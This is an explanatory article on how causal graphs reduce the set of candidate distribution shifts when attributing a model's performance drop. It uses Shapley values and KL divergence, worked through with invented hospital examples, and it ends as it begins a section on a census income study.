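# How causal graphs restrict the distribution shifts considered in feature attribution

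## Distribution shifts, causal graphs and Shapley values

A distribution shift is any difference between the data used to train a predictive model and the data on which the model later runs. Shifts often make predictions worse, and whoever maintains the model then has to work out which change in the data is responsible. Attribution methods assign each candidate change a share of the drop in performance. The number of possible candidates grows exponentially with the number of input variables, but a causal graph, a diagram of which variables directly cause which others, reduces it to one per variable.

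Many of the field's examples come from hospitals, because hospitals differ in patients, equipment and routine. *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* reports on a model that predicts death in intensive care, trained on the American database MIMIC. The model had an AUROC of 0.942 on MIMIC patients but 0.489 on records from Amsterdam, without retraining. (AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing gives 0.5.) The Amsterdam result is an extreme case, as the same model scored 0.834 and 0.868 on two other databases. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* reports losses of roughly 6 to 11.5 points out of 100 for mortality models moved between two hospital datasets.

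An invented example with three variables illustrates the definitions. A hospital records each patient's age (younger or older), blood pressure (normal or low) and whether the patient died. Half of the patients are older. Low blood pressure occurs in 10% of younger patients and 30% of older ones. Among younger patients, the risk of death is 2% with normal blood pressure and 12% with low blood pressure. Among older patients, the corresponding risks are 10% and 40%. The hospital trains a model that reproduces these four risks exactly, and a second hospital then adopts the model.

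### Source, target and the usual kinds of shift

The joint distribution of the three variables gives the probability of each of the eight combinations of their values. A marginal distribution covers one or a few variables and ignores the rest. For example, 20% of all patients at the first hospital have low blood pressure. A conditional distribution covers one variable among cases where others have known values, such as blood pressure among older patients. The first hospital's joint distribution is the source, and the second hospital's is the target.

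Machine-learning papers usually write all the inputs as X and the outcome as Y. The joint distribution then factors as P(X) × P(Y | X) or as P(Y) × P(X | Y), and the common names for shifts refer to changes in these factors. Covariate shift is a change in P(X) that, in strict usage, leaves P(Y | X) unchanged. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on younger patients and used on older ones. Outcome shift, which that paper and many others call concept shift, is a change in P(Y | X), as when a revised treatment protocol alters what happens to patients with the same measurements. Label shift is a change in P(Y) that leaves P(X | Y) unchanged. Terminology varies, and *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (Tasche, 2026) lists "population drift" as another name for covariate shift, and "prior probability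 shift" and "target shift" as other names for label shift.

Label shift makes most sense when the outcome causes the inputs. Diseases cause symptoms, as *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) puts it, so a disease can become more common while its symptoms stay the same. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, call the prediction of a cause from its effect "anticausal". Their example is skin cancer, where a biopsy result stands for the disease that produced the lesion's appearance in the image. A model that predicts death from age and blood pressure instead predicts an effect from its causes.

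These categories are coarse. Butler and colleagues point out that the categories ignore causal structure, and that in healthcare several parts of the distribution usually change together. In the invented case, P(X) is the joint distribution of age and blood pressure, so a finding of covariate shift doesn't show whether the second hospital has older patients or treats blood pressure differently, and these problems have different remedies.

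### The causal graph and its factorisation

A causal graph has one node per variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly causes, with no path of arrows leading back to its starting point. In the example, arrows run from age to blood pressure, from age to death, and from blood pressure to death. The parents of a variable are its direct causes, so death has two parents, blood pressure has one and age has none. The descendants of a variable are the variables reachable from it by following arrows.

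Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, use the term causal mechanism for the distribution of one variable given its parents. The joint distribution is the product of all the mechanisms, which is the causal factorisation:

P(X1, …, Xn) = P(X1 | parents of X1) × … × P(Xn | parents of Xn)

For the hospital this gives

P(age, blood pressure, death) = P(age) × P(blood pressure | age) × P(death | age, blood pressure)

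The product is valid if the causal Markov condition holds, meaning that once the values of a variable's parents are known, its other non-descendants provide no further information about it. A hidden common cause of two variables in the graph generally breaks this condition.

Multiplying P(death), P(blood pressure | death) and P(age | blood pressure, death) gives the same joint distribution, even though this order is not causal. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) call such alternatives entangled in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*. The choice of order matters when something changes. Suppose that 80% of the second hospital's patients are older and that the two hospitals are otherwise identical.

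| Quantity | First hospital (source) | Second hospital (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Older patients | 50% | 80% |
| Low blood pressure, all patients | 20% | 26% |
| Deaths, all patients | 11% | 15.8% |
| Low blood pressure among younger / older patients | 10% / 30% | 10% / 30% |
| Older patients among those with low blood pressure | 75% | 92.3% |

Only the mechanism for age has changed, but all three marginals have shifted because blood pressure and death are descendants of age. An analyst who compared the hospitals one variable at a time would therefore report three shifts. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, argue against listing marginals for this reason, since the list attributes the effects of one changed mechanism to everything downstream of it. Conditionals taken against the causal direction are also misleading. In the last row, the distribution of age given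 blood pressure has changed, although the way age affects blood pressure has not.

The model's four risks are still exactly right in the second hospital, so this is covariate shift in the strict sense. But its average squared error rises from 0.082 to 0.114, because the second hospital has more of the patients whose outcomes are hard to predict. Deaths are also more common there, but this is not a label shift, because P(X | Y) changes too. Older patients make up 86% of the deaths in the first hospital and 96% in the second.

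### Mechanisms that can change separately

Reading the table as a single change in age requires an assumption that Schölkopf and colleagues call the principle of independent causal mechanisms. Under this principle, changing one mechanism does not change the others, and knowing some mechanisms gives no information about another. The idea is old in economics, and Schölkopf and colleagues cite Trygve Haavelmo's early work and a criterion attributed to Herbert Simon.

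Their example uses weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have different distributions of altitude, so their joint distributions of altitude and temperature also differ. The distribution of temperature given altitude should be nearly the same in both, since it reflects the physics by which altitude affects temperature. Factorising the joint distribution the other way, into the distribution of temperature and the distribution of altitude given temperature, gives two factors that both differ between the countries.

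Mechanisms can be independent even when the variables are dependent. Age and blood pressure are strongly related in both hospitals; the assumption is only that a hospital's age mix can change without changing how age affects blood pressure. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) gives a reason to expect this in a two-variable system where X causes Y. For P(Y) to change while P(X | Y) stayed fixed, P(X) and P(Y | X) would have to change together in a contrived way. Ordinary disturbances each act on one part of the system, so they are unlikely to produce such matching changes.

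Schölkopf and colleagues also propose the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which says that small changes in a distribution usually affect only some of the mechanisms. This is a stronger assumption, and they qualify it with "tend to" and "usually". A hospital that opens a geriatric ward may well change its age mix and its management of blood pressure at the same time. The causal factorisation can still describe this as two changed mechanisms, but the explanation will be less sparse.

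Omitting a variable from the graph is a more serious problem. *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019) discusses a well-known model of death from pneumonia, trained on hospitalised patients. Among these patients, those with asthma died less often because the hospital was more likely to admit them directly to intensive care. The model was meant to help decide whom to admit, but asthma does not protect patients who are not yet in hospital. If the graph includes intensive care, the changed mechanism is the admission policy, and the risk of death given pneumonia, asthma and intensive care is stable. If the graph omits it, the same policy change looks like an outcome shift, as though asthma itself had become more dangerous.

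### Dividing a total with the Shapley value

When several mechanisms change at once, their separate effects rarely sum to the total change. Suppose 80% of the second hospital's patients are older, and 50% of its older patients have low blood pressure, compared with 30% at the first hospital. The death rate is now 20.6%, a rise of 9.6 percentage points. Switching only the age mix would have raised the rate by 4.8 points, to 15.8%, and switching only the blood-pressure mechanism would have raised it by 3 points, to 14%. Each of these single switches gives a hybrid distribution, a joint distribution with some mechanisms from the target and the rest from the source. The separate rises sum to 7.8 points. The remaining 1.8 points come from the combination, because the worse blood pressure affects only older patients and there are now more of them.

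Switching the mechanisms one at a time always accounts for the full 9.6 points, but how much is attributed to each mechanism depends on the order. Budhathoki and colleagues warn that this makes the choice of a single order arbitrary.

| Order of switching | Share of age | Share of blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Age first | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Blood pressure first | 6.6 | 3.0 |
| Average | 5.7 | 3.9 |

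The averages in the last row are Shapley values. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised the value for cooperative games, in which players form coalitions and each coalition S has a payoff v(S). As Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, defines it, the players line up in a random order, all orders being equally likely, and the value of player i is the expected increase in payoff when i joins those ahead in the line. Counting the orders gives an equivalent formula for n players:

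φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of players in S. With two players, both weights are ½, so the formula gives ½ × 4.8 + ½ × (9.6 − 3.0) = 5.7 for age.

The shares sum to the total payoff, a property called efficiency. A player that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero. If P(death | age, blood pressure) joined the example as a third player, its share would be zero because that mechanism is the same in both hospitals, and the other two shares would not change. Symmetry means that players whose contributions are always equal get equal shares. Additivity means that a player's share in the sum of two games is the sum of its shares in each. The Shapley value is the only division with these four properties.

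That uniqueness holds only after someone has chosen the players and the payoff. Even then, the formula splits the 1.8 points of combined effect equally, 0.9 to each mechanism, by convention and not because of any fact about the hospitals. A share can also be negative, as may happen when the payoff is the increase in a model's error and a change makes patients easier to predict.

### Features as players and distributions as players

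The best-known use of the Shapley value in machine learning is SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017). SHAP explains a single prediction by dividing it among the model's input features, which are the players. A coalition is a set of features whose values are known, and its payoff is the model's expected output given those values, minus the average output.

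For an older patient with low blood pressure in the first hospital, the model predicts 40%, against an average of 11%, so there are 29 percentage points to divide between the two features. Knowing only that the patient is older raises the expected prediction to 19%, and knowing only that the blood pressure is low raises it to 33%. Averaging each feature's contribution over the two orders in which they can be added gives age 7.5 points and blood pressure 21.5.

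Blood pressure dominates here, whereas age had the larger share of the difference between the hospitals. Both results are correct because they divide different totals. The 29 points concern one patient and the first hospital's distribution, while the 9.6 points concern the distributions of both hospitals and no particular patient. A feature can have a large share in many predictions and still explain none of the change between the hospitals if its distribution is the same in both.

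The two lists of players also differ. Death is the outcome, so it can't be a player in an attribution to input features, but the mechanism P(death | age, blood pressure) can be a player in an attribution to distributions. So can the mechanism of a variable that the model does not use, if that variable affects others that matter. Zhang and colleagues use the mechanisms in the causal factorisation as players, so the graph determines the candidate set, which is the set of distributions among which the method may divide the blame. In SHAP, the players are the model's inputs, and a causal graph can change only the payoff, by changing how unknown feature values are filled in.

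## How many shifts are possible and how many a graph leaves

Zhang and colleagues state that the number of candidate shifts grows exponentially and that a causal graph reduces it. They do not give exact numbers, but these can be worked out by simple counting.

### Counting the distributions

Every marginal or conditional distribution has the form P(A | B), where A is the set of variables it describes and B is the set it conditions on. A must contain at least one variable, B may be empty, and no variable can be in both. Choosing a distribution therefore means placing each of the n variables in A, in B or in neither, which gives 3^n arrangements. A is empty in 2^n of these, since each variable then has only two possible places, and an empty A describes nothing. The number of distributions is therefore

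3^n − 2^n

The marginals are the cases where B is empty. Each variable is then either in A or left out, so there are 2^n − 1 marginals, excluding the empty A. One of them is the joint distribution of all n variables.

Many methods consider only distributions of one variable at a time. With n variables, there are n choices for that variable and 2^(n−1) subsets of the others to condition on, which gives n × 2^(n−1) distributions. The same number arises in searching for the graph that best fits a dataset. *A Simple Approach for Finding the Globally Optimal Bayesian Network Structure* (Silander and Myllymäki, 2012) does this by scoring every variable with every possible set of parents. Its largest example has 29 variables, which by this formula takes about 7.8 billion scores.

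| Variables | All distributions | Marginals | Distributions of one variable | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19 | 7 | 12 | 3 |
| 5 | 211 | 31 | 80 | 5 |
| 6 | 665 | 63 | 192 | 6 |
| 20 | 3,485,735,825 | 1,048,575 | 10,485,760 | 20 |

The marginals and the distributions of one variable overlap, because P(X1) is both. Each extra variable roughly triples the total.

A long list of candidate shifts leads to false alarms even before attribution begins. Suppose nothing has changed between source and target, and an analyst tests every distribution for a change at the usual 5% significance level. These tests would produce about 11 false alarms on average with five variables, and about 174 million with 20. Testing only the 20 mechanisms would produce one on average.

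### Five mechanisms in place of 211 distributions

Zhang and colleagues use a synthetic example with five variables. Y is the outcome to predict, X1, X2 and X3 are the model's inputs, and G is an attribute that the model does not see. Arrows run from G to Y and from Y to X1, while X2 and X3 each have both G and Y as parents. The causal factorisation is

P(G, Y, X1, X2, X3) = P(G) × P(Y | G) × P(X1 | Y) × P(X2 | G, Y) × P(X3 | G, Y)

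The candidate set consists of these five factors. Leaving out the other 206 distributions loses nothing, because they can change only if at least one of the five does. The five factors determine the joint distribution, which determines all the others. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) turns this into a diagnostic rule that a shift in any variable must come from a change in the marginal of a variable without parents or in the distribution of some variable given its parents.

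In the other direction, one changed mechanism usually alters a large part of the full list. Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022), in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*, show how to read the affected distributions off the graph. They add a node for the dataset that a record comes from, with arrows to the variables whose mechanisms differ between datasets. A conditional distribution then changes exactly when the graph leaves its variable dependent on the dataset node, given the variables conditioned on. (This assumes that no effects cancel out exactly.)

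Suppose that only P(X3 | G, Y) changes. By the rule, 139 of the 211 distributions then change. One is P(G | X3), even though G is a cause of X3 and G itself has not changed. P(X1 | Y, X3) stays the same, because X1 does not depend on X3 once Y is known. An analyst with the full list of changes would still have to work out that the change in P(X3 | G, Y) explains all 139.

### What the graph adds to the chain rule

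It takes no causal knowledge to get from 211 candidates to five. The chain rule of probability writes any joint distribution as a product of n factors, one per variable, each conditioned on all the variables that come earlier in some chosen order. For example,

P(X3) × P(X2 | X3) × P(X1 | X2, X3) × P(Y | X1, X2, X3) × P(G | Y, X1, X2, X3)

is also exactly equal to the joint distribution. There are n! possible orders, which is 120 for five variables and about 2.4 × 10^18 for 20. Every order gives n factors, so the number n is not what the graph contributes.

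The graph determines which factors to use. In the hospital example, when the second hospital differs only in its age mix, the causal factorisation attributes the whole 4.8-point rise in the death rate to P(age). If the factors instead follow the order death, blood pressure, age, the first factor is P(death), and switching it to its target version raises the death rate by 4.8 points by definition. The other two factors cannot affect the death rate, so their shares are zero. The shares still sum correctly, but the explanation is circular because it attributes the rise in the death rate to the change in P(death).

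The graph also makes the conditioning sets smaller. In the order G, Y, X1, X2, X3, the chain rule conditions the last variable on the four others, while the graph conditions it on G and Y alone. If all five variables were binary, the chain-rule factors would require estimating 31 probabilities and the mechanisms only 13. Six of the 120 orders agree with the arrows, since G and Y must come first, in that order, and the three inputs can follow in any order. Dropping the unnecessary conditions from any of the six gives the same five mechanisms.

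The graph makes it plausible that few factors have changed. Perry and colleagues prove a version of this for two variables. If X1 causes X2 and either P(X1) or P(X2 | X1) changes, then both factors of the reverse factorisation, P(X2) and P(X1 | X2), change. For larger graphs, they prove that a change in a variable's true mechanism also changes that variable's factor under every other graph. The true graph therefore never has more changed factors than a wrong one, though it may have equally many.

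These proofs compare graphs, but they do not show that few mechanisms change in any particular case. That is still an assumption, called the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis. Perry and colleagues require only that at least one mechanism changes and at least one does not, and they say that even this is hard to verify. Two papers from 2026 still assume sparsity. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* gives each mechanism a small prior probability of shifting in a new domain. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* assumes that any given mechanism has a probability below one half of differing between two contexts. It also distinguishes shifts in the real mechanisms from those an analyst observes when some common causes are hidden, and treats variables that often shift together as a sign of a hidden cause.

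### Why the full list cannot serve as the players

Even with unlimited computing power, the Shapley formula could not be applied to all 211 distributions. Every coalition needs a payoff, such as the model's error under a hybrid distribution, so every coalition must define a joint distribution. Most coalitions from the full list do not, because the list includes the joint distribution itself, and whichever version of it a coalition uses, source or target, determines the other 210. The only joint distributions available are therefore the source and the target.

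Even with the joint distribution removed from the list, P(X1), P(X2 | X1) and P(X1 | X2) cannot all be players in the same game, because the first two determine the third. Arnold, Castillo and Sarabia (2001), in *Conditionally Specified Distributions*, give the exact conditions under which P(X1 | X2) and P(X2 | X1) can belong to the same joint distribution. Both must be positive for the same pairs of values, their ratio must split into a function of X1 multiplied by a function of X2, and a further condition ensures that the probabilities can sum to one. They remark that it is very easy to write down pairs that fail this test.

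For two binary variables with no zero probabilities, the condition is that both conditionals have the same odds ratio. At the first hospital, the odds of low blood pressure are 3.86 times as high for older patients as for younger ones. The odds of being older are likewise 3.86 times as high for patients with low blood pressure as for those with normal blood pressure. In the earlier example with two changes, 50% of the second hospital's older patients have low blood pressure, and the odds ratio there is 9. A coalition that takes P(blood pressure | age) from the second hospital and P(age | blood pressure) from the first would need a population whose odds ratio is both 9 and 3.86, which is impossible.

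A list of candidate shifts can have the right length and still fail. Zhang and colleagues mention two simple candidate sets, each with n members, that someone without a graph might try. One contains the marginal distribution of each variable, and the other contains the distribution of each variable given all the others.

| Candidate set for five variables | Members | What a coalition defines |
|---|---|---|
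| All distributions | 211 | Usually nothing, because the members contradict each other |
| Marginal of each variable | 5 | Many joint distributions, because marginals leave the dependence open |
| Each variable given the other four | 5 | Usually nothing, because the members contradict each other |
| Chain-rule factors in any order | 5 | Exactly one joint distribution |
| Mechanisms | 5 | Exactly one joint distribution |

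The last two rows are valid because one can generate data from such a product one variable at a time. In the five-variable graph, one draws G from P(G), then Y given G, then the three inputs given G and Y. Each factor can come from either the source or the target, provided it is defined for the parent values already drawn. If the first hospital had no older patients, for instance, its data would not contain a distribution of blood pressure for them, so a hybrid with the second hospital's age mix would be undefined.

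The argument also assumes that source and target share one graph. Budhathoki and colleagues explicitly consider only cases where mechanisms change and the graph does not. If an arrow exists in only one dataset, the shared graph can still include it, with a mechanism in the other dataset that does not depend on that parent. But if the direction of cause and effect reverses between the datasets, they have no common list of mechanisms to switch.

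### The coalitions that remain

Each mechanism in a coalition game is either switched or not, so n mechanisms form 2^n coalitions. The five-variable graph has 32. One is the source and another is the target, and an analyst can measure the model's error directly on both. The other 30 are hybrids that no hospital or other data source has produced, so the analyst has to estimate their payoffs.

The Shapley value averages over all 120 orders of switching the five mechanisms, but it needs at most 32 payoffs, since a payoff depends only on which mechanisms have been switched, not the order. For each mechanism, the formula compares the payoffs with and without it for every coalition of the other four, which makes 5 × 2^4 = 80 comparisons. This is also the number of distributions of one variable, because each of the five variables can be conditioned on any subset of the other four.

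The graph reduces the candidate shifts from 3.5 billion to 20, but an exact Shapley calculation over 20 mechanisms still involves 1,048,576 coalitions. Budhathoki and colleagues give its worst-case complexity as proportional to 2^n for n mechanisms. Zhang and colleagues use the exact formula only for small candidate sets and approximate it for larger ones.

Sparsity, if it holds, reduces the number of distinct hybrids, because switching a mechanism that is the same in source and target has no effect. If only three of the 20 mechanisms have changed, there are eight distinct hybrids, counting the source and the target. To use this, the analyst must first establish which 17 have not changed.

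### Grouping variables into nodes

A node in a causal graph can be a vector, that is, several variables treated as one. Many more people could draw a reliable graph of six groups of clinical variables than one of 20 separate variables. In a study of intensive-care patients, Zhang and colleagues represent 20 variables with six nodes: age, demographics, elective surgery, vital signs, laboratory results and death. Vital signs cover five measurements, including heart rate and temperature, and laboratory results cover seven.

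Grouping the variables reduces the candidate mechanisms from 20 to six and the coalitions from about a million to 64. The analyst also doesn't need to know the arrows among the five vital signs, because their mechanism is the joint distribution of all five given the group's parents. A hidden common cause that affects only those five is also harmless, because its effects stay inside one factor.

Grouping variables makes the attribution less detailed. If a hospital changes only how it takes temperatures, the analyst can attribute the shift only to vital signs as a whole. Grouping can also create a cycle that the individual variables do not have. Low blood pressure can raise the level of urea in the blood, and high potassium can slow the heart, so there are arrows in both directions between vital signs and laboratory results, which a graph without cycles can't include. Merging the two groups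 would remove the cycle and leave five mechanisms, but lose even more detail.

Pixels in an image have to be grouped. A picture of only 1,000 pixels, treated as 1,000 variables, would have more than 10^477 marginal and conditional distributions, and no single pixel has a mechanism to which anyone would want to attribute a performance drop. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) treats a whole scan as one node. It studies a model that outlines lesions in the brain's white matter. The candidate causes of a performance drop are the acquisition mechanism, which produces the image, and the annotation mechanism, by which radiologists mark the lesions. At a new hospital, a different scanner would change the acquisition mechanism, and different marking habits would change the annotation mechanism.

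### Knowing only the order in time

Causes come before their effects, so time stamps can replace part of the graph. Schölkopf and colleagues note that time order may provide extra information about causality. If the time order of all the variables is known and there are no hidden common causes, the order is nearly as useful as the graph. Each variable's parents come before it, so by the causal Markov condition, its distribution given all earlier variables equals its distribution given its parents alone. The chain-rule factors in time order are therefore the mechanisms, conditioned on more variables than necessary.

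An analyst who knows the order of the variables still doesn't know which conditions to drop from each factor. With five variables, there are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 possible parent sets if the order is known and 80 if it isn't. The analyst can also keep all the conditions, but then needs more data to estimate each factor.

Often the order is only partly known, for example when a nurse records several measurements in the same minute. The simultaneous variables can then form one vector-valued node. The coarsest version has two groups, an earlier and a later one. Singh, Xia and colleagues (*Who experiences large model decay and why?*, 2025) use it to define a partial shift in the inputs, where a chosen subset takes its target distribution and the remaining inputs keep their source distribution given that subset. They point out that such a shift may occur if the chosen inputs causally precede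 the rest. Since they do not assume a graph, they have to consider many possible subsets, and they say that searching over every such shift is computationally intractable.

### Several graphs that fit equally well

Data from a single distribution usually can't identify one graph. Budhathoki and colleagues explain that standard methods for learning graphs recover only a Markov equivalence class, a set of graphs that imply the same conditional independences. Two graphs belong to the same class when they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same cases of two unconnected variables both pointing to a third.

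In the hospital example, every pair of variables is connected, so there are no conditional independences. All six orders of the three variables give a graph that fits the data perfectly, and together these graphs contain all 12 distributions of one variable, so the data exclude none of them. The data do exclude some distributions in the five-variable example, because four of the graph's ten possible connections are missing. Its class contains 13 graphs, which together use 23 of the 80 distributions. An analyst should not combine the 23 into one candidate set, because they would contradict each other in the way described above, but can run the attribution separately for each of the 13 graphs, with five mechanisms each time, and see which conclusions agree.

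A little outside knowledge can rule out most of the class. If the analyst knows that X1, X2 and X3 come after G and Y, only two of the 13 graphs remain, and they differ only in whether G causes Y or Y causes G. The mechanisms for the three inputs are the same in both graphs, so the analyst is unsure only whether the other two candidates are P(G) and P(Y | G) or P(Y) and P(G | Y).

The shift itself may be enough to identify the true graph. The true graph never has more changed factors than a wrong one, so Perry and colleagues choose the graph with the fewest changes, counted over all pairs of datasets. If only P(Y | G) has changed, the graph with an arrow from G to Y has one changed factor, while the graph with the arrow reversed has two, P(Y) and P(G | Y). If P(G) and P(Y | G) have both changed, both graphs normally have two changed factors, and the method can't choose between them.

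Perry and colleagues prove that their method selects the true graph with a probability that approaches one as the number of datasets grows, provided that each mechanism changes sometimes but not always. On measurements of 11 proteins under nine experimental conditions, it selected a single graph that mostly matched the accepted network. Attribution, however, often has only two datasets, one source and one target. If P(G) and P(Y | G) each changed independently with probability one half, the direction of the arrow between G and Y could be determined in only half of such comparisons, those where exactly one of the two changed.

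## Attributing a changed distribution to causal mechanisms

If distributions change because mechanisms change, an explanation of a changed distribution should identify which mechanisms changed. For example, a hospital can tighten its rules for intensive care, but nobody can directly change the distribution of age among patients with low blood pressure.

Budhathoki and colleagues at Amazon turned this argument into an attribution method in 2021. One of their motivating cases is a retailer whose stock levels changed during the COVID-19 pandemic. Standard tests can show that two samples come from different distributions, but the retailer also needs to know whether demand, suppliers or its own ordering system is responsible. The method attributes a change in the data themselves and does not require a predictive model.

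### Switching a set of mechanisms

Let T be the set of variables whose mechanisms are switched to their target versions. The hybrid distribution for T is

P_T(X1, …, Xn) = ∏ (j in T) P_target(Xj | parents of Xj) × ∏ (j not in T) P_source(Xj | parents of Xj)

Switching replaces a whole conditional distribution, so it covers any change in how a variable depends on its parents. In one example from Budhathoki and colleagues, X2 equals twice X1 plus noise in the source, and the cube of X1 plus noise in the target. They exclude cases such as adversarial attacks, which can alter the joint distribution arbitrarily.

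In a variation on the hospital example, the outcome is admission to intensive care, which staff decide from blood pressure alone. The graph is therefore a chain from age to blood pressure to admission. All three mechanisms differ between the hospitals.

| Mechanism | First hospital (source) | Second hospital (target) |
|---|---|---|
| P(age) | 50% older | 80% older |
| P(blood pressure \| age) | Low in 10% of younger, 30% of older | Low in 10% of younger, 50% of older |
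| P(admission \| blood pressure) | 10% if normal, 60% if low | 10% if normal, 40% if low |

The first hospital admits 20% of its patients to intensive care and the second admits 22.6%.

### Splitting the change in the joint distribution

To divide a change, one first has to measure it. Budhathoki and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two distributions of the same variables is

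D(target ‖ source) = Σ P_target(x) × log [ P_target(x) / P_source(x) ]

The sum runs over all combinations of values x. The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Both joint distributions are products of mechanisms, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum of logarithms, one per mechanism. The whole divergence therefore splits exactly:

D(target ‖ source) = Σ (over j) D( P_target(Xj | parents) ‖ P_source(Xj | parents) )

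Each term on the right is the divergence between the two versions of a mechanism, calculated for every combination of parent values and averaged using the target's frequencies for those values. In the chain, the term for age is 0.193. For blood pressure, the divergence is 0.087 among older patients and zero among younger ones. Older patients make up 80% of the target, so the term is 0.070. For admission, the divergence is 0.081 among patients with low blood pressure, who make up 42% of the target, so the term is 0.034. The three terms sum to 0.297.

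This division needs no Shapley values, because the terms do not depend on the order in which mechanisms are switched. A term can't be negative, and an unchanged mechanism gets exactly zero. But each term depends on more than its own mechanism. If fewer patients in the target had low blood pressure, the same change in the admission rule would contribute less. Budhathoki and colleagues acknowledge this and consider it hard, if not impossible, to avoid.

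The KL divergence is also asymmetric. Swapping the source and target in the example gives a total of 0.281, with blood pressure contributing 0.041 instead of 0.070. When a distribution changes over time, Budhathoki and colleagues prefer to measure the new data against the old model, but in a comparison of two hospitals there is no natural choice of which one to treat as the source.

### Why one variable needs Shapley values

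Usually the question is about a single variable, such as why admissions rose. The KL divergence between the two marginal distributions of admission is only 0.002, less than a hundredth of the sum of the three terms. This divergence does not split into one term per mechanism because the marginal distribution is a sum over all values of age and blood pressure, and the logarithm of a sum does not separate by mechanism. Changes can also cancel inside that sum, here because the second hospital has more patients with low blood pressure but admits fewer of them.

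For a single variable, Budhathoki and colleagues therefore switch the mechanisms one at a time and use the Shapley value to average each mechanism's effect over all orders. The quantity they attribute can be the KL divergence of the variable's marginal from its source version, or the change in a summary such as the mean, median or variance. If the summary is the admission rate, it is computed for each of the chain's eight hybrids, which include the source and the target.

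| Mechanisms switched to target | Low blood pressure | Admission rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20.0% |
| Age | 26% | 23.0% |
| Blood pressure | 30% | 25.0% |
| Age, blood pressure | 42% | 31.0% |
| Admission | 20% | 16.0% |
| Age, admission | 26% | 17.8% |
| Blood pressure, admission | 30% | 19.0% |
| All three | 42% | 22.6% |

The Shapley values are +3.5 percentage points for age, +5.1 for blood pressure and −6.0 for admission, which sum to the observed rise of 2.6. The stricter admission rule has the largest effect on admissions and the age mix the smallest, the reverse of their order in the joint divergence. An analyst therefore has to decide whether to measure how much a mechanism has changed or how much that change affects a given variable.

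With the KL divergence as the payoff, the shares are about 0.005, 0.007 and −0.010. A negative share means that, on average, switching the mechanism brings the distribution of admission closer to its source version. The mean is easier to interpret because these shares don't show whether admissions rose or fell.

### Testing whether a mechanism has changed

The calculation so far assumes exact knowledge of every mechanism. In practice, an analyst estimates each one separately from each dataset, and the two estimates differ even if the mechanism is the same. Suppose both hospitals admit 60% of patients with low blood pressure and each has records of 200 such patients. By chance alone, the two observed admission rates will differ by about four percentage points on average. The analyst would then attribute part of the change to a mechanism that has not changed.

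Budhathoki and colleagues therefore test each mechanism first. They stack the two datasets and add a column that labels each record as source or target, which plays the same role as Perry and colleagues' dataset node. They then test whether Xj is independent of this label given Xj's parents. In the chain, the overall admission rate depends on the label, but the test compares only patients with the same blood pressure. Because the form of any dependence is unknown, they use a kernel-based test, which does not assume one.

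If the test finds no dependence, the mechanism gets a share of zero, and the analyst can estimate it once from the combined data, which makes the estimate more precise. But the test can miss a real change. If it missed the new admission rule in the chain, and the datasets were the same size, the combined data would give an admission rate of 46% for patients with low blood pressure. The remaining two shares would then sum to a rise of 8.0 points, when the actual rise is 2.6. The analyst can catch such errors simply by comparing the sum of the shares with the observed change.

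A hidden common cause can produce the opposite error. Suppose frail patients are more likely to have low blood pressure and, at any given blood pressure, more likely to need intensive care, but nobody records frailty. A new drug then lowers blood pressure in patients who are not frail. The group with low blood pressure now has a smaller proportion of frail patients, so its admission rate falls. The test would report a changed admission mechanism even though the admission rule is the same.

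Rahman, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Conditional Independence*, show that in this situation independence tests cannot distinguish a change in blood pressure alone from a change in both mechanisms. Another constraint sometimes can. Let X be blood pressure and Y admission, both with two possible values, and suppose that the hidden cause has the same distribution in both datasets. If only the mechanism of X has changed, then for every x and y

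P(X = x, Y = y | source) + P(X = x, Y ≠ y | target) ≤ 1

If 60% of all source patients have low blood pressure and are admitted, while 50% of all target patients have low blood pressure and are not admitted, the two shares add up to 110%. Because the sum exceeds 100%, the admission mechanism must have changed too. Only large changes push the sum above 100%. When it is at or below 100%, both explanations may remain possible.

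### A simulation with known answers

Budhathoki and colleagues checked their estimates on simulated data in which a target variable is the sum of one to four independent causes and Gaussian noise. They shifted the means of a random subset of the variables. Because the system is additive, each variable's correct share of the change in the target's mean is the size of its own shift. They gave the method the correct graph and measured the total absolute error of the estimated shares.

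With linear regression as the model of each mechanism, the error was close to zero regardless of the size of the shifts. It averaged 0.29 for shifts between 1 and 5, even with samples of 500 observations. The error was larger with gradient-boosted trees, a flexible method that combines many small decision trees, and it grew with the size of the shift. Larger samples reduced it, but not to the level of linear regression.

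The comparison favours linear regression because the simulated system is itself linear. The trees' weakness still matters because a hybrid distribution may require evaluating the source version of a mechanism at parent values that are rare in the source data. A tree predicts a constant value beyond the range of its training data, so it can't follow a trend there. The simulation used the correct graph throughout, so it does not test the choice of graph. It also does not test the averaging over orders, because every order gives the same shares in an additive system.

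### The income gap between men and women

The real-data study in the 2021 paper compares men and women in American census data from 1994. After removing incomplete records, Budhathoki and colleagues had data on 30,718 people and used education, occupation and income as variables. The data record only whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, so the study's "mean income" is the proportion of people who did.

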